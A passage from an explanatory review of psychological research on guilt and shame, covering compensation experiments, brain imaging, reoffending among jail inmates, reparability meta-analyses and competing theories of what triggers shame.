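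Zhu and colleagues found that harm raised guilt more than it raised shame (coefficients of 0.74 and 0.23), while responsibility raised shame more than it raised guilt (0.93 and 0.57). They had predicted both results from Sznycer's evolutionary account, in which guilt is about undervaluing others and shame is about being devalued by them.

The harm result fits that account well. The responsibility result is harder to interpret, because a student with full responsibility was also the only one of four players to misjudge the dots. People can be ashamed of doing worse than others even when nobody is hurt.

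Both guilt and shame predicted how many tokens the students gave, but guilt predicted it more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.22 against 0.10 for shame (p = .011 for the difference). Students felt about as much guilt as shame on average, so guilt's stronger link to giving was not just due to their feeling more of it. If the coefficients are in the scales' own units, as their size suggests, a student who felt five points guiltier about one outcome than another gave about one token more for it, at the same level of shame. Five extra points of shame went with about half a token more.

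The experiment is less conclusive about whether guilt caused the giving. Zhu and colleagues controlled the harm and the responsibility, but not the guilt. A student might have thought that a stronger shock deserved more compensation. Guilt would also rise with the shock, so guilt and compensation would rise together even if guilt had no effect on the payments. The students also rated their feelings after they had made all their payments, so some may have remembered being generous and concluded that they must have felt guilty. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from memory may be imprecise, but worried that asking during the game would influence the students' decisions.

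The students were not anonymous either. According to the cover story, the receiver would visit the laboratory later and see how each player had behaved. A student who wanted the receiver to think well of them had a reason to pay, and a stronger reason after a worse shock. The study therefore does not show what guilty people do when nobody will ever know. The students also could not hide or leave, so shame could affect only how much they paid.

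Before the game, the students also filled in the GASP. Their scores for feeling bad about their behaviour and for resolving to do better correlated with the tokens they gave, at .39 and .33. The two shame scores correlated at .20 and .16, which could be chance. This pattern agrees with the other results, but 42 people are too few to show much. The true correlation behind the .39 could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .6, and the plausible range for the .20 overlaps most of that.

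### Working out what is owed

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the rule that the students used to turn harm and responsibility into tokens. They fitted eight formulas to each student's choices, and the best was:

U(D) = −|κ × H/W + η − D|

D is the number of tokens the student gives, and U is how satisfactory the student finds that amount. H is the level of harm, from 1 to 4. W is the number of players who got the answer wrong, including the student, so H/W is the student's share of the harm if everyone at fault splits it equally. κ (kappa) is how many tokens the student thinks each unit of that share deserves. η (eta) is a fixed amount the student adds whatever happened. The vertical bars mean only the size of the gap matters, so the student dislikes giving too much as much as giving too little.

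Suppose κ is 2 and η is 1. If the student alone caused the strongest shock, they think 2 × 4/1 + 1 = 9 tokens is the right payment. If one other player was also wrong, this falls to 5.

The main rival formula multiplied harm by responsibility, defined as 5 − W, which runs from 4 when the student is alone at fault to 1 when everyone is. The table shows the payment each formula implies for the strongest shock. The constants for the rival formula (0.5 and 1) make the two formulas agree at both ends of that range.

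| Players at fault | Dividing the harm | Multiplying harm by responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

If people divide the harm, the first extra person at fault reduces their payment the most, whereas if they multiply, each extra person reduces it by the same amount. Division fitted the students' choices better. Zhu and colleagues connect this with diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to feel less obliged to act when others share the obligation.

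This form of diffusion of responsibility need not leave the victim worse off. Ignoring η, if each of the W people at fault pays κ × H/W, the victim receives κ × H in total, whatever the value of W. The victim receives less only if some of them don't pay, and the students could not see what the others gave.

The best formula has no term for the student's own money. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the students disregarded their self-interest, perhaps because they could lose at most 5 yuan in a round while the receiver was getting electric shocks. That seems too strong. The formulas that included self-interest had this form:

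U(D) = θ(10 − D) − (1 − θ)|T − D|

T is the payment the student thinks is right, and θ (theta) is the weight they put on keeping money. Below T, each extra token costs the student θ in money and gains them 1 − θ in fairness, so the best choice is still exactly T as long as θ is less than one half. A moderately greedy student would therefore aim for the same payment as a selfless one, and the greed would show up only in the pattern of their errors. A student could also be stingy just because their κ and η are low. Zhu and colleagues had to leave one student out of the modelling because that student never gave anything.

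The formula predicts the exact number of tokens 31% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing among the 11 options. It includes neither guilt nor shame. κ reflects every motive a student had for compensating the receiver, including any that Zhu and colleagues did not measure, such as feeling indebted to the receiver. Students with a higher κ tended to make payments that followed their guilt and shame more closely, so both emotions probably contribute to κ.

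### What the brain scans add

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In Zhu and colleagues' scans, no area responded significantly to the level of harm alone. As the student's share of the harm, H/W, rose, activity fell in the striatum, which is involved in judging how good or bad something is, and in the posterior insula, which earlier researchers had connected with unequal divisions of money. No area responded to harm multiplied by responsibility. This agrees with the choice data, where division also did better than multiplication.

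In the scans, students whose shame rose most steeply with responsibility had weaker responses around the temporoparietal junction to their share of the harm. People use this area when working out what others think and feel. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these students were considering the victim's experience less. If so, that would help to explain why shame leads to less repair than guilt does. But each brain area takes part in many tasks, so activity in one area is weak evidence about what someone was thinking.

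Zhu and colleagues also report that guilt-driven and shame-driven compensation use different brain areas, but the evidence is thin. For both emotions, students whose payments followed the emotion more closely had more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which people use in thinking about themselves and others. The left temporal pole reached significance only for guilt, and the left lateral prefrontal cortex and parts of the parietal lobe only for shame. An area can reach significance for one emotion and just miss it for the other without differing between them, so the researchers also compared the two directly. Only the lateral prefrontal cortex came close to a significant difference (p = .053). They could not test the temporal pole properly because the temporal pole result disappeared in 27 of 42 runs when they repeated the analysis leaving out one student at a time.

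Earlier imaging research also identified the areas that guilt and shame share more clearly than the areas that distinguish them. Piretti and colleagues pooled scans of 571 people in studies of guilt and 439 in studies of shame or embarrassment. Both sets of studies found activity in the left anterior insula, where Zhu and colleagues also found more activity in students with a higher κ. The guilt studies also found activity near the left temporoparietal junction, but a direct comparison of the two sets found no area that was significantly more active in guilt. It did find more activity for shame and embarrassment in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in the distress of pain and rejection. However, *Two Sides of the Same Coin in Female Borderline Personality Disorder* lists the dorsal part of that area among those that guilt and shame share.

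The lateral prefrontal result has some independent support. *A New Conceptualization of the Conscience* summarises a review by Bastin and colleagues, who found that studies of shame were more likely to report activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They thought this might be because shame takes more mental effort to control. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shame involves more strategy, because an ashamed person can compensate the victim, hide or attack, while a guilty person mostly relieves the feeling by compensating the victim. The scans can't show which explanation is right.

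Most of the studies that Piretti and colleagues pooled used written scripts, pictures or memories to provoke guilt or shame. Only five of the guilt studies and one of the shame studies used a game with other people. Someone reading a script has nobody to compensate, so these studies may reveal little about how guilt leads people to repair harm.

### Who pays for the repair

In the shock game, the students could compensate the receiver only out of their own tokens. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) examined what happens when the compensation can come from someone else. In a series of experiments that used several ways of provoking guilt and several measures of behaviour, guilty people treated their victim better at the expense of other people around them, rather than at their own.

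Suppose someone has 9 euros to divide between themselves, a friend they have let down and a third person. In a neutral mood, they might give each person 3 euros. If they felt guilty, they might give the friend 5, keep 3 and leave the third person with 1. These figures are made up, but de Hooge and colleagues describe this pattern. Similarly, the forklift driver might cover his injured colleague's shifts by dropping shifts he had promised to cover for somebody else.

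The finding limits how far researchers can generalise from the evidence on guilt and kindness. In a two-person game, a guilty person who pays the victim more looks generous. When a third person is present, the same payment may just move money from that person to the victim. An AGI given a motive modelled closely on human guilt might put the people it had harmed ahead of everyone else, including people with greater needs.

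The results also show that guilt directs people's attention to one particular victim. This could mean that guilty people care about the victim, or about their relationship with the victim. De Hooge (2012), in *The exemplary social emotion guilt*, tested this by having another person repair the damage. In five experiments, the person who had caused the harm then felt less guilty, had less intention to make amends and behaved less generously. De Hooge concludes that guilt depends on whether someone has repaired the damage, not on the relationship with the victim.

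De Hooge's results suggest that people feel less guilty when someone else repairs the harm. That repair should not help so much if guilt is mainly about keeping the victim's goodwill, because the victim still has a reason to resent the person who did the harm, and that person has lost a chance to show remorse. If the driver's employer hired a temporary worker to cover the injured woman's shifts and paid the woman in full, she might be even less impressed by a driver who did nothing, yet the results suggest that he would feel less guilty. But guilty people who stop being generous once someone has fixed the damage seem to care about that damage, without any wider concern for the person who suffered it.

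Other evidence suggests that the relationship does matter. Nelissen (2014), in *Relational utility as a moderator of guilt in social interactions*, found that how useful a relationship is to someone may affect how guilty they feel. The two findings are compatible, because people may feel guiltier about harming a partner they need and then feel better once the harm has gone, whoever removed it. Acceptance by a particular partner would then influence how strong guilt is at the start, but would not be what ends it.

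### When there is nothing to repair

Guilty people may punish themselves when they cannot compensate the victim. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg found this in two studies, reported in *When guilt evokes self-punishment* (2009). In one, people imagined a situation that would make them feel guilty and said how willing they would be to enjoy themselves afterwards. In the other, people could impose penalties on themselves. Guilt made people less willing to enjoy themselves or led them to choose penalties, but only when they had no opportunity to compensate the victim. Nelissen and Zeelenberg called this the "Dobby effect", after the house-elf in Harry Potter who hurts himself when he has done wrong.

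Self-punishment does nothing for the victim. It may relieve the guilt, or it may show other people that the guilty person is sorry, in which case acceptance by others matters after all. Either way, people seem to want something from reparation besides the victim's recovery. The finding that people punish themselves when they cannot compensate the victim also suggests that guilt is most useful when people can act on it.

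Research on depression is consistent with this. On average, guilt is less closely linked than shame to depressive symptoms, but the link varies a good deal between kinds of guilt. In *Shame, guilt, and depressive symptoms*, "contextual-maladaptive" guilt, in which people exaggerate their responsibility for events they could not control, correlated at .39 with depressive symptoms. "Generalized" guilt, a free-floating feeling that is not about any particular event, correlated at .42. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from the .43 for shame.

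In both kinds of guilt, the person has nothing to put right. Someone who feels responsible for a sister's death in an earthquake cannot compensate her, and someone who feels guilty about nothing in particular does not know whom to apologise to. Researchers usually describe guilt as healthy when it is about a specific act with a specific victim. Even that kind may have a drawback, since the more guilt-prone children in Hendriks and colleagues' study were also more anxious.

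Part of the correlation between guilt and depression comes from how researchers measure depression. The correlation was .33 on questionnaires about depressive symptoms that include a question about guilt, and .21 on those that don't. Shame's correlation with depressive symptoms also varied, from .56 for seeing oneself as inferior in other people's eyes to .42 for having a low opinion of oneself.

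These figures don't show what causes what. Excessive guilt is a symptom of depression, so some people in these studies may have felt guilty because they were depressed. This seems most likely for free-floating guilt, since no event explains it.

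## Does shame lead people to hide and to get angry?

A guilty person can usually do something about the harm, such as apologising or paying for it. On the classic account of shame, which June Tangney and her colleagues have done most to develop, an ashamed person sees no way to make amends and tries to escape.

Suppose the forklift driver feels ashamed. He takes the accident as proof that he is a careless, worthless man, when all he did was ignore a warning light once. He could easily resolve to stop for warning lights, but he has no idea how to become a different person. Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?* quotes Tangney's group as saying that people generally find it easier to change objectionable behaviour than an objectionable self. So he avoids his colleague and stays away from the canteen. He still can't stop thinking about the accident, and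 he begins to tell himself that the supervisor should never have let the truck out with that light on. This externalisation of blame should relieve his shame, because people feel ashamed only of failings they trace to themselves, but it also gives him somebody to be angry with.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because each could happen without the next. He might think badly of himself and not hide, or hide without blaming anyone.

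### Shame-prone people and anger

The best-known evidence on anger comes from questionnaires. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study in which Tangney's group gave 1,099 people, 729 of them children or adolescents, versions of the TOSCA and scales of anger and aggression. The more shame-prone participants reported more aggression and more malicious intentions when they were angry. The more guilt-prone participants reported less aggression and were more likely to talk the matter over without hostility, correct what had gone wrong or look at it in a different way.

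In two earlier studies, of 243 and 252 undergraduates, shame-prone students reported more resentment, irritability and suspicion, and they blamed other people more when things went wrong. They also reported more indirect hostility, such as gossiping about someone or slamming a door, but no more direct hostility. That is roughly what you would expect from people who resent others and also want to avoid them. Researchers later found that blaming others accounted for the link between shame and aggression among college students, adolescents and adult prisoners, so shame-prone people who do not blame others do not seem to be especially aggressive.

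These studies have the weaknesses of the TOSCA. Dempsey points out one that matters particularly here, that its scenarios leave out the non-moral failures that cause most shame. A person who feels ashamed after losing a match but guilty after letting down a friend would get a low shame score. High scorers feel ashamed even when guilt would make more sense, and they may have other difficulties that also make them angry.

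Single episodes of shame seem less closely linked to aggression. When 124 Italian undergraduates recalled a recent episode and rated their reactions, shame was associated with feeling like a failure and looking away from people, but apparently not with aggressive urges. Hendriks and colleagues' own study of children and adolescents linked shame-proneness mainly to inward problems such as anxiety and depression.

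Whether shame leads to anger seems to depend on what sets off the shame. Dempsey reports that Hejdenberg and Andrews found a link between shame and anger only when people were responding to criticism and put-downs, and that a generally angry temperament did not explain it. *Exploring the relationship between shame and anger*, a thesis based partly on interviews, suggests that someone who openly disapproves of you gives you a target, so you can turn the bad feeling about yourself into hostility towards them. People who had attended anger management described a mixture of anger and shame after put-downs and had trouble telling the two apart.

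If this is right, the driver would be much more likely to get angry if a workmate mocked him in front of the others than if he brooded alone at home. But insults make people angry for reasons unrelated to shame. An insult might cause shame and anger without either causing the other, and questionnaires and interviews can't easily rule this out.

### Shame and secrets

Keeping a secret is one way of hiding, so studying people's secrets is a more direct way to test whether shame makes them hide. In one study, people who were more ashamed of a secret found their minds wandering to it more often, while people who felt more guilt about it found this happening slightly less often. Neither emotion was associated with concealing the secret more often in conversation. But everyone in the study was already keeping the secret, so the result doesn't show whether shame had led them to start.

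Four later studies, with 800 people and more than 10,500 secrets, looked at how well people cope with their secrets. Participants went through a list of 38 kinds of secret, from theft and infidelity to being unhappy at work. In the first two studies, they rated each secret they kept for shame, for guilt and for how capable they felt of dealing with it, all on seven-point scales. With guilt held constant, a secret that scored one point higher on shame scored 0.17 points lower on coping in one study and 0.14 lower in the other. With shame held constant, a secret that scored one point higher on guilt scored 0.05 and 0.04 points lower on coping. Shame and guilt about the same secret correlated at more than .8, so the two ratings differed fairly little.

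The other two studies were experiments. For each secret, participants chose the one of three statements that best fitted their situation. For some secrets all three statements expressed shame ("I feel like a bad person"), and for others all three expressed guilt ("I feel sorry about something I have done"). Participants felt 0.23 points better able to cope after choosing a guilt statement than after choosing a shame statement, and thought the secret was doing less harm to their lives. The last study added statements about anger for comparison. Shame statements lowered people's sense of coping by 0.22 points relative to anger, and guilt statements made no clear difference. So the gap between guilt and shame came mainly from shame making people feel less able to cope.

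One of the three shame statements was "I feel helpless", which weakens the result. Someone who has just agreed that a secret makes them feel helpless is bound to rate their ability to cope lower. The researchers also took their measurements immediately, and they say the effects were probably temporary. The studies give some support to the idea that ashamed people see no remedy, but much less to the idea that shame makes people hide. The researchers suggest that shame might eventually lead people to confess, because other experiments have found that ashamed people look for company.

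### Jail inmates and reoffending

In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) studied 476 inmates of a county jail near Washington, D.C., using arrest records, which are a harder test than questionnaires. They measured guilt-proneness, shame-proneness and externalisation of blame soon after the inmates arrived. A year after release, they interviewed 332 of them about arrests and crimes. They also obtained official arrest records for 446 of the inmates.

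They measured shame and guilt with a version of the TOSCA for offenders. *Assessing Jail Inmates’ Proneness to Shame and Guilt* (Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier trial of this version on 550 inmates facing felony charges, 379 men and 171 women.

As Tangney and colleagues had expected, the more guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend in their first year out, whether or not they blamed other people. Shame-proneness alone did not predict reoffending, but when the researchers included blame in the analysis, they found two opposite effects that offset each other. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame others, and inmates who blamed others were more likely to reoffend. But among inmates who blamed others to the same degree, the more shame-prone were less likely to reoffend.

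Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that inmates whose shame score is one standard deviation above average have, on average, a blame score 0.5 standard deviations above average. Suppose also that, at a given level of shame, each standard deviation of blame raises a measure of reoffending by 0.3. Shame then raises reoffending by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 through blame. If shame also lowers reoffending by 0.12 at any given level of blame, the total effect is 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03. This is close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that shame doesn't matter.

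According to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*, ashamed inmates who blame others tend to return to crime, while ashamed inmates who don't blame others tend to stay out of jail. This goes a little further than the analysis, which estimates average relationships across all the inmates and does not sort them into two types. Shame-prone inmates mostly do blame others, so there may be few who feel a lot of shame and hardly blame anyone else.

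The analysis also assumes that shame comes before blame. Tangney and colleagues measured both at the same time, so a third trait that produces both, such as sensitivity to criticism, would fit their data equally well. Also, 144 of the 476 inmates did not give the later interview. If shame-prone people are more likely to avoid such interviews, the interviews would miss some of their offences, although the arrest records should include some of these.

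More surprisingly, both paths came mainly from the shame scale's items about wanting to hide, not from those about thinking badly of oneself. On the classic account, harsh self-judgment causes the harm, but here it mattered little unless the person also wanted to hide. Wanting to hide was associated with less reoffending as well as more blame. Tangney and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which Pacific Standard reports. Inmates who withdraw from people after release also withdraw from friends who might lead them back into crime. Or they may use the time alone to think, and so foresee how ashamed they would be if arrested again. The study tested neither explanation, and the first has little to do with conscience, because avoiding those friends for any other reason would have the same benefit.

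In a smaller study of 97 adolescent offenders, guilt was also linked to less reoffending, and it improved predictions even after accounting for established risk factors. But shame was linked to more reoffending. So the result for guilt has held up in both groups, but it is less certain that shame can protect against reoffending.

Tangney and Stuewig have also claimed that psychopaths are the only people with no capacity for shame, and concluded that in groups like prisoners some shame is better than no self-critical emotion. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, a critique of research based on the TOSCA, questions limiting this conclusion to such groups, arguing that if shame is related to moral sensibility among prisoners, it is hard to see why that wouldn't be true of everyone else.

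### Ashamed people who seek company

Ilona de Hooge thinks psychologists have misread much of their evidence on shame. In *The General Sociometer Shame* (2014), she points out that studies usually compare shame with guilt, regret or embarrassment, and she knew of none that compared it with a neutral state. In 1996, for instance, Tangney and colleagues asked people to recall an episode of shame and say how much they had wanted to hide and how much to make amends. People recalling shame had wanted to make amends more than to hide. But they had wanted to hide more than people recalling guilt had, so shame became known as the emotion that makes people hide. Nico Frijda and colleagues found in 1989 that shame went with a stronger wish than guilt did, both to disappear and to undo what had happened.

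De Hooge also objects to the wording of the questions. People who agree that they "wanted to sink into the ground" may want to be inconspicuous without wanting to be alone. She doubts that studying shame-prone people shows how shame affects people in general, because someone who feels ashamed once may try to put things right, while someone who feels ashamed every week may have learned that trying does not help.

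Her own experiments, with Marcel Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans, compared ashamed people with people in a neutral state. The researchers made people feel ashamed by having them imagine a scene, remember an episode or go through an embarrassing experience in the laboratory. They then asked about two motives, restoring a damaged self-image and protecting it from further damage. Shame strengthened both, and in at least half of the studies the wish to restore was stronger than the wish to protect. Ashamed people were keener than others to repeat a task they had done badly and to take on new challenges. But when they were likely to fail again, the wish to restore weakened and they preferred to avoid the situation.

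In another set of experiments, people chose between being alone and being with somebody else. Most people who felt ashamed chose company, even when the other person had seen what they were ashamed of. Most of those who felt guilty chose to be alone, unless the other person was their victim. People in a neutral state had no clear preference. This evidence suggests that guilt, too, can make people withdraw from those they have not harmed.

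People who choose company may not behave well in it, as de Hooge acknowledges, so the group also had people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player had ten coins, worth 50 cents each to their owner and €1 each to the other player, and decided how many to give away without knowing what the other would do. If both players gave everything, they ended up with €10 each, compared with €5 each if both kept everything. Ashamed players gave more than players in a neutral state, especially when the other player knew what had made them ashamed.

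That last detail fits De Hooge's view that shame warns people that they risk exclusion from their groups and motivates them to win back their place, since the obvious people to impress are the ones who know about the failing. A 2019 study of unfair treatment found a similar pattern with anger. Shame could even reduce people's anger at someone who had treated them unfairly, if that person knew what they were ashamed of.

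This evidence shows that ashamed people do not always hide or lash out, but not that they rarely do. Laboratory shame is probably milder than the shame of causing a serious accident, and experimenters can't ethically produce shame strong enough to make people move to another town. Participants also had no particular reason to expect the others to reject them. De Hooge lists people's expectations about how others will respond as an open question.

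### Shame, inferiority and rejection

Nicolay Gausel and Colin Wayne Leach offered a different explanation of why researchers disagree. In *Concern for self-image and social image in the management of moral failure* (2011), they argued that researchers have been using "shame" for several feelings. After a moral failure, people may worry about their self-image (what the failure reveals about them) or their social image (what others will think). If they conclude they have a particular flaw, they feel shame, and they want to improve and make amends. If they conclude they are inadequate altogether, they feel inferior. If they think others will condemn them, they feel rejected, and then they want to hide or defend themselves.

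In Gausel and Leach's sense, a driver would feel shame if he decided that he had been careless at work and needed to change. If he thought everyone at the warehouse now despised him, he would feel rejected, and that feeling would keep him out of the canteen. Questionnaires that put "I am careless" and "they all despise me" on the same scale would therefore mix a feeling that motivates repair with one that motivates hiding.

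Research on offenders fits this fairly well. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* compares offenders who met their victims through mediation with others who only went through the courts. Before mediation, the two groups gave similar answers, except that those heading for mediation felt more awkward about meeting the victim. Afterwards, the mediation group scored higher on taking responsibility, guilt, shame and empathy for the victim. Their shame rose along with their guilt and empathy, and they had little fear of condemnation or rejection either before or after.

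Mediation is usually voluntary, though, so the offenders who took part may have been readier to change even if their first answers did not show it. Blaming the victim also remained about as common as before in both groups, so owning up and blaming someone else are apparently more compatible than the classic account suggests.

But Gausel and Leach's approach can make shame constructive by definition. If researchers call the feeling "shame" only when people want to improve, and "rejection" or "inferiority" when they want to hide, the finding that shame is constructive becomes less interesting. In *Moving beyond "shame is bad"*, their review of the conflicting research, Cibich, Woodyatt and Wenzel (2016) warn that ever narrower definitions lose the complexity of what people experience. They keep the broad word and ask when shame becomes a problem. They argue that shame normally alerts people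 to a threat to their status or relationships and moves them to repair the damage, but becomes a problem when people avoid the matter. They think avoidance is more likely when the damage seems beyond repair. Whether it seems so depends on how people see themselves, the others involved and what they did, and on what they think they would have to give up to repair it.

This would explain why shame looks so different across studies. De Hooge's participants could redo the task or give away some coins. People who had kept a secret for years might see no way to repair anything without revealing it.

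### Can the failure be repaired?

The largest test of this idea is Leach and Cidam's meta-analysis, *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation*, which pooled 90 samples with 12,364 people. They examined how shame related to constructive responses, meaning attempts to help others or improve oneself, and whether this depended on how easily people could repair the failure.

The results are given as g, a difference measured in standard deviations. When the failure was more reparable, shame was linked to more constructive responses (g = 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.55). The average ashamed person was more constructive than roughly 68% of the comparison group. When the failure was less reparable, shame was linked to less constructive responses (g = −0.34, from −0.53 to −0.14), and the average ashamed person was more constructive than only about 37% of the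 comparison group. Shame was also linked to more constructive responses when people could repair their social image, but that estimate is imprecise (g = 0.37, from 0.06 to 0.68).

For 42 of the samples they could compare shame with guilt.

| Situation | Shame and constructive responses (g) | Guilt and constructive responses (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure more reparable | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Failure less reparable | −0.08 | 0.27 |

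When people can put things right more easily (first row), guilt and shame are about equally linked to constructive behaviour. When they have trouble doing so (second row), guilt is still linked to it but shame isn't. Between the two rows, the figure for shame changes by 0.52 and the figure for guilt by only 0.16. So the common claim that guilt is constructive and shame isn't holds only when people have trouble putting things right.

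Perhaps guilty people can usually find something worth doing. The driver can't heal his colleague's broken wrist, but he can cover her shifts, and if she had died he could still help her family. Someone worried about being defective has fewer such options. This is a guess, and guilt doesn't always lead to useful action. In Nelissen and Zeelenberg's experiments, for example, some people penalised themselves.

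A meta-analysis can't show what causes the difference, because the studies of reparable failures probably differed from the others in many ways, including how serious the failures were. The figure for shame after less reparable failures also depends a good deal on which studies are included: it was −0.34 in the full set of samples and −0.08 in the smaller one.

The two explanations also overlap. If people feel shame over what they cannot control, as Tracy and Robins hold, then sorting episodes into guilt and shame also sorts them, to some extent, into the reparable and the irreparable. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes experiments by Conway and Peetz in which people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms then behaved better, as if to make up for it, while people who thought about their wrongdoing abstractly acted consistently with it. Thinking about a specific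 act may improve behavior because it makes the wrong look fixable. Reparability would then explain why guilt's focus on the act matters.

But reparability can't be the whole explanation, because guilt and shame differ even when repair is equally easy. In Zhu and colleagues' electric-shock game, students could compensate the victim after every mistake, yet guilt predicted their payments about twice as strongly as shame did. Zhu and colleagues measured money going to the victim, whereas Leach and Cidam's meta-analysis also counted people's efforts to improve themselves. An ashamed student who resolved to judge the dots more carefully would count as constructive there, but would not have helped the person getting the shocks.

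Guilt and shame therefore seem to differ in whom they benefit. Guilty people mostly try to help the victim, sometimes at a third person's expense. De Hooge's ashamed players gave most to people who knew about their failing, whether or not the players had harmed them, and the motive she measured was a wish to improve their own self-image. She infers that if shame makes people do whatever will get them accepted, it should lead someone who wants to join a violent gang to pick pockets if the gang expects it.

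## What does shame respond to: wrongdoing, low rank or being valued less?

If de Hooge is right about the gang, ashamed people mainly want acceptance. Many psychologists disagree. Some think shame begins with how people judge themselves, whatever anyone else thinks, and others think it is a reaction to ranking below someone. The forklift accident can't settle this, because the driver was careless, his supervisor has power over him and his workmates now think less of him. Researchers need situations in which only one of these is true.

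### Does shame need an audience?

Tangney, like Tracy and Robins, thinks people feel ashamed when they fall short of their own standards and blame something lasting about themselves. On this view, other people's opinions don't cause shame. Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek wrote in 2007 that "people focus on others' evaluations because they are feeling shame, not vice versa".

*The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) rejects this view but describes the main evidence for it. In 1996, Tangney and three colleagues analysed people's accounts of real episodes and found that shame was no more likely than guilt when other people were present. This counts against Benedict's contrast between public shame and private guilt, but it is a poor test of whether shame depends on other people, because someone can be alone and still be thinking about what others will think. The driver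 who sits in his kitchen dreading the canteen would be counted as ashamed without an audience.

While preparing *Managing shame* (2011), a study of how people cope with shame, Leeming and Boyle asked 19 people to describe any experience of shame, and every answer involved relations with others. For the main study, they analysed 50 written accounts from students and staff at a British university. These people described other people's judgements as central to their shame, and recovering from it usually meant repairing their position with others as well as thinking better of themselves. But Leeming and Boyle had asked them for episodes that happened in front of somebody, so only the 19 earlier answers bear on whether shame needs other people.

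Experiments that vary exposure are a better test. In the 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, public exposure affected shame more than guilt. Yikang Zhang and colleagues later repeated its first experiment as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the methods before data are collected. FORRT's *The role of public exposure in moral and nonmoral shame and guilt*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the attempt as failed because exposure and people's moral beliefs influenced shame and guilt alike. The participants do not seem to have treated the two words as synonyms, though. *Reply to PCIRR-S2 decision letter*, the team's answer to the reviewers, reports that shame ratings predicted supposedly shame-related reactions better than guilt ratings did.

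The failed replication is evidence against defining shame by exposure. It doesn't support the idea that other people's opinions are irrelevant to shame, though, because exposure still affected shame.

Tracy and Ibasco (2026) offer the newest support for the self-judgement view. They found that people felt more shame or guilt when they fell below expectations than when they met or exceeded them. But someone who falls below expectations has usually disappointed other people too, so the result also fits the view that shame is a response to being valued less.

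### Being beneath somebody

The clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert thinks shame descends from the way animals submit to stronger rivals. In his social rank theory, as Leeming and Boyle describe it, ashamed people feel inferior to someone critical and powerful. This critic may be a real person or one they imagine, so the theory can also explain shame that people feel in private.

Ashamed people lower their heads, slump and avoid eye contact, much as an animal does when it gives way to a stronger one before a fight turns serious. This resemblance makes it plausible that shame developed from submission. But it is weaker evidence about what causes shame now, because people also hang their heads in front of friends and equals when they want forgiveness.

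Questionnaires also give some support to the idea that shame responds to low rank. The meta-analysis of depression linked symptoms more closely to feeling inferior in other people's eyes than to having a low opinion of oneself, which suggests that the comparison with others does more harm. But a person who agrees that others look down on them might mean either that they have a low position or that people they like have stopped caring about them, and only the first is about rank.

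The anthropologist Daniel Fessler compared shame among Californians and people in Bengkulu, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra. Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018) report that Californians' accounts of shame were associated with accounts resembling guilt, but accounts from Bengkulu were not. Californians also put shame closer to guilt when listing synonyms. Kollareth and colleagues add that the usual translations of "shame" in Spanish and in Malayalam, a language of southern India, may also lack a moral sense. The close connection between shame and wrongdoing might therefore be partly a feature of English or, as Fessler suggests, of individualistic cultures.

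Fessler concluded that people have two kinds of shame. The older kind responds to being subordinate. The newer kind responds to breaking a norm and encourages people to conform to the standards that cooperation depends on. If he is right, a villager could feel ashamed in front of a high official without having done anything wrong and without the official thinking badly of them. The language evidence supports his claim that shame does not require wrongdoing, but it is less clear that low rank causes the shame in those cases.

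Rank seems to affect what people find shameful. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2019), in *Are Pride and Shame Dissociable Components of a Culturally Universal Status Management*, used data from 2,751 people in 14 countries to study status in a hierarchy. Shame tracked losses of status, and pride tracked gains. But the things that lower people's status also tend to make others value them less.

### Being valued less

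According to Sznycer's "information threat theory", shame evolved to deal with the danger of being valued less by others, whose help people once needed to survive. Robertson and colleagues cite a study of the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow food in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Of the people studied, 65% had at some time been so ill or injured that they survived only because family and friends fed them. Someone whom nobody valued might have starved. In his account, shame discourages people from doing things that would make others value them less, makes them hide discreditable facts, and limits the damage if the facts get out.

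On this theory, shame should rise and fall with the disapproval that an act would cause, because too much shame would make people miss good opportunities and too little would lose them their friends. Suppose a waiter could steal $50 from a shared tip box, and would lose help and goodwill worth $400 to him if his workmates found out. If there is a one in four chance that they will find out, his expected loss is $100, and he should leave the money alone. If the chance is one in ten, his expected loss is $40, and shame should no longer stop him. These numbers are made up, but Sznycer's group do say that the strength of shame should depend on the probability of discovery.

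Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, tested this in the United States, India and Israel. They wrote 29 unflattering descriptions of people, such as "He has poor table manners" and "He has no idea how to load or fire a gun". One group in each country rated how negatively they would view someone of their own age and sex who fit each description. A separate group rated how much shame they would feel if the description fit them. The researchers then checked whether the descriptions that the first group rated most negatively, on average, were also the ones that the second group rated most shameful.

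People tended to give higher shame ratings to the situations that others disapproved of more. The correlation was 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel, where the researchers used 24 of the 29 situations. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so nobody could have adjusted their shame ratings to match their own disapproval. The correlations compare situations, not people, so they don't mean a researcher could predict how ashamed any one person would feel.

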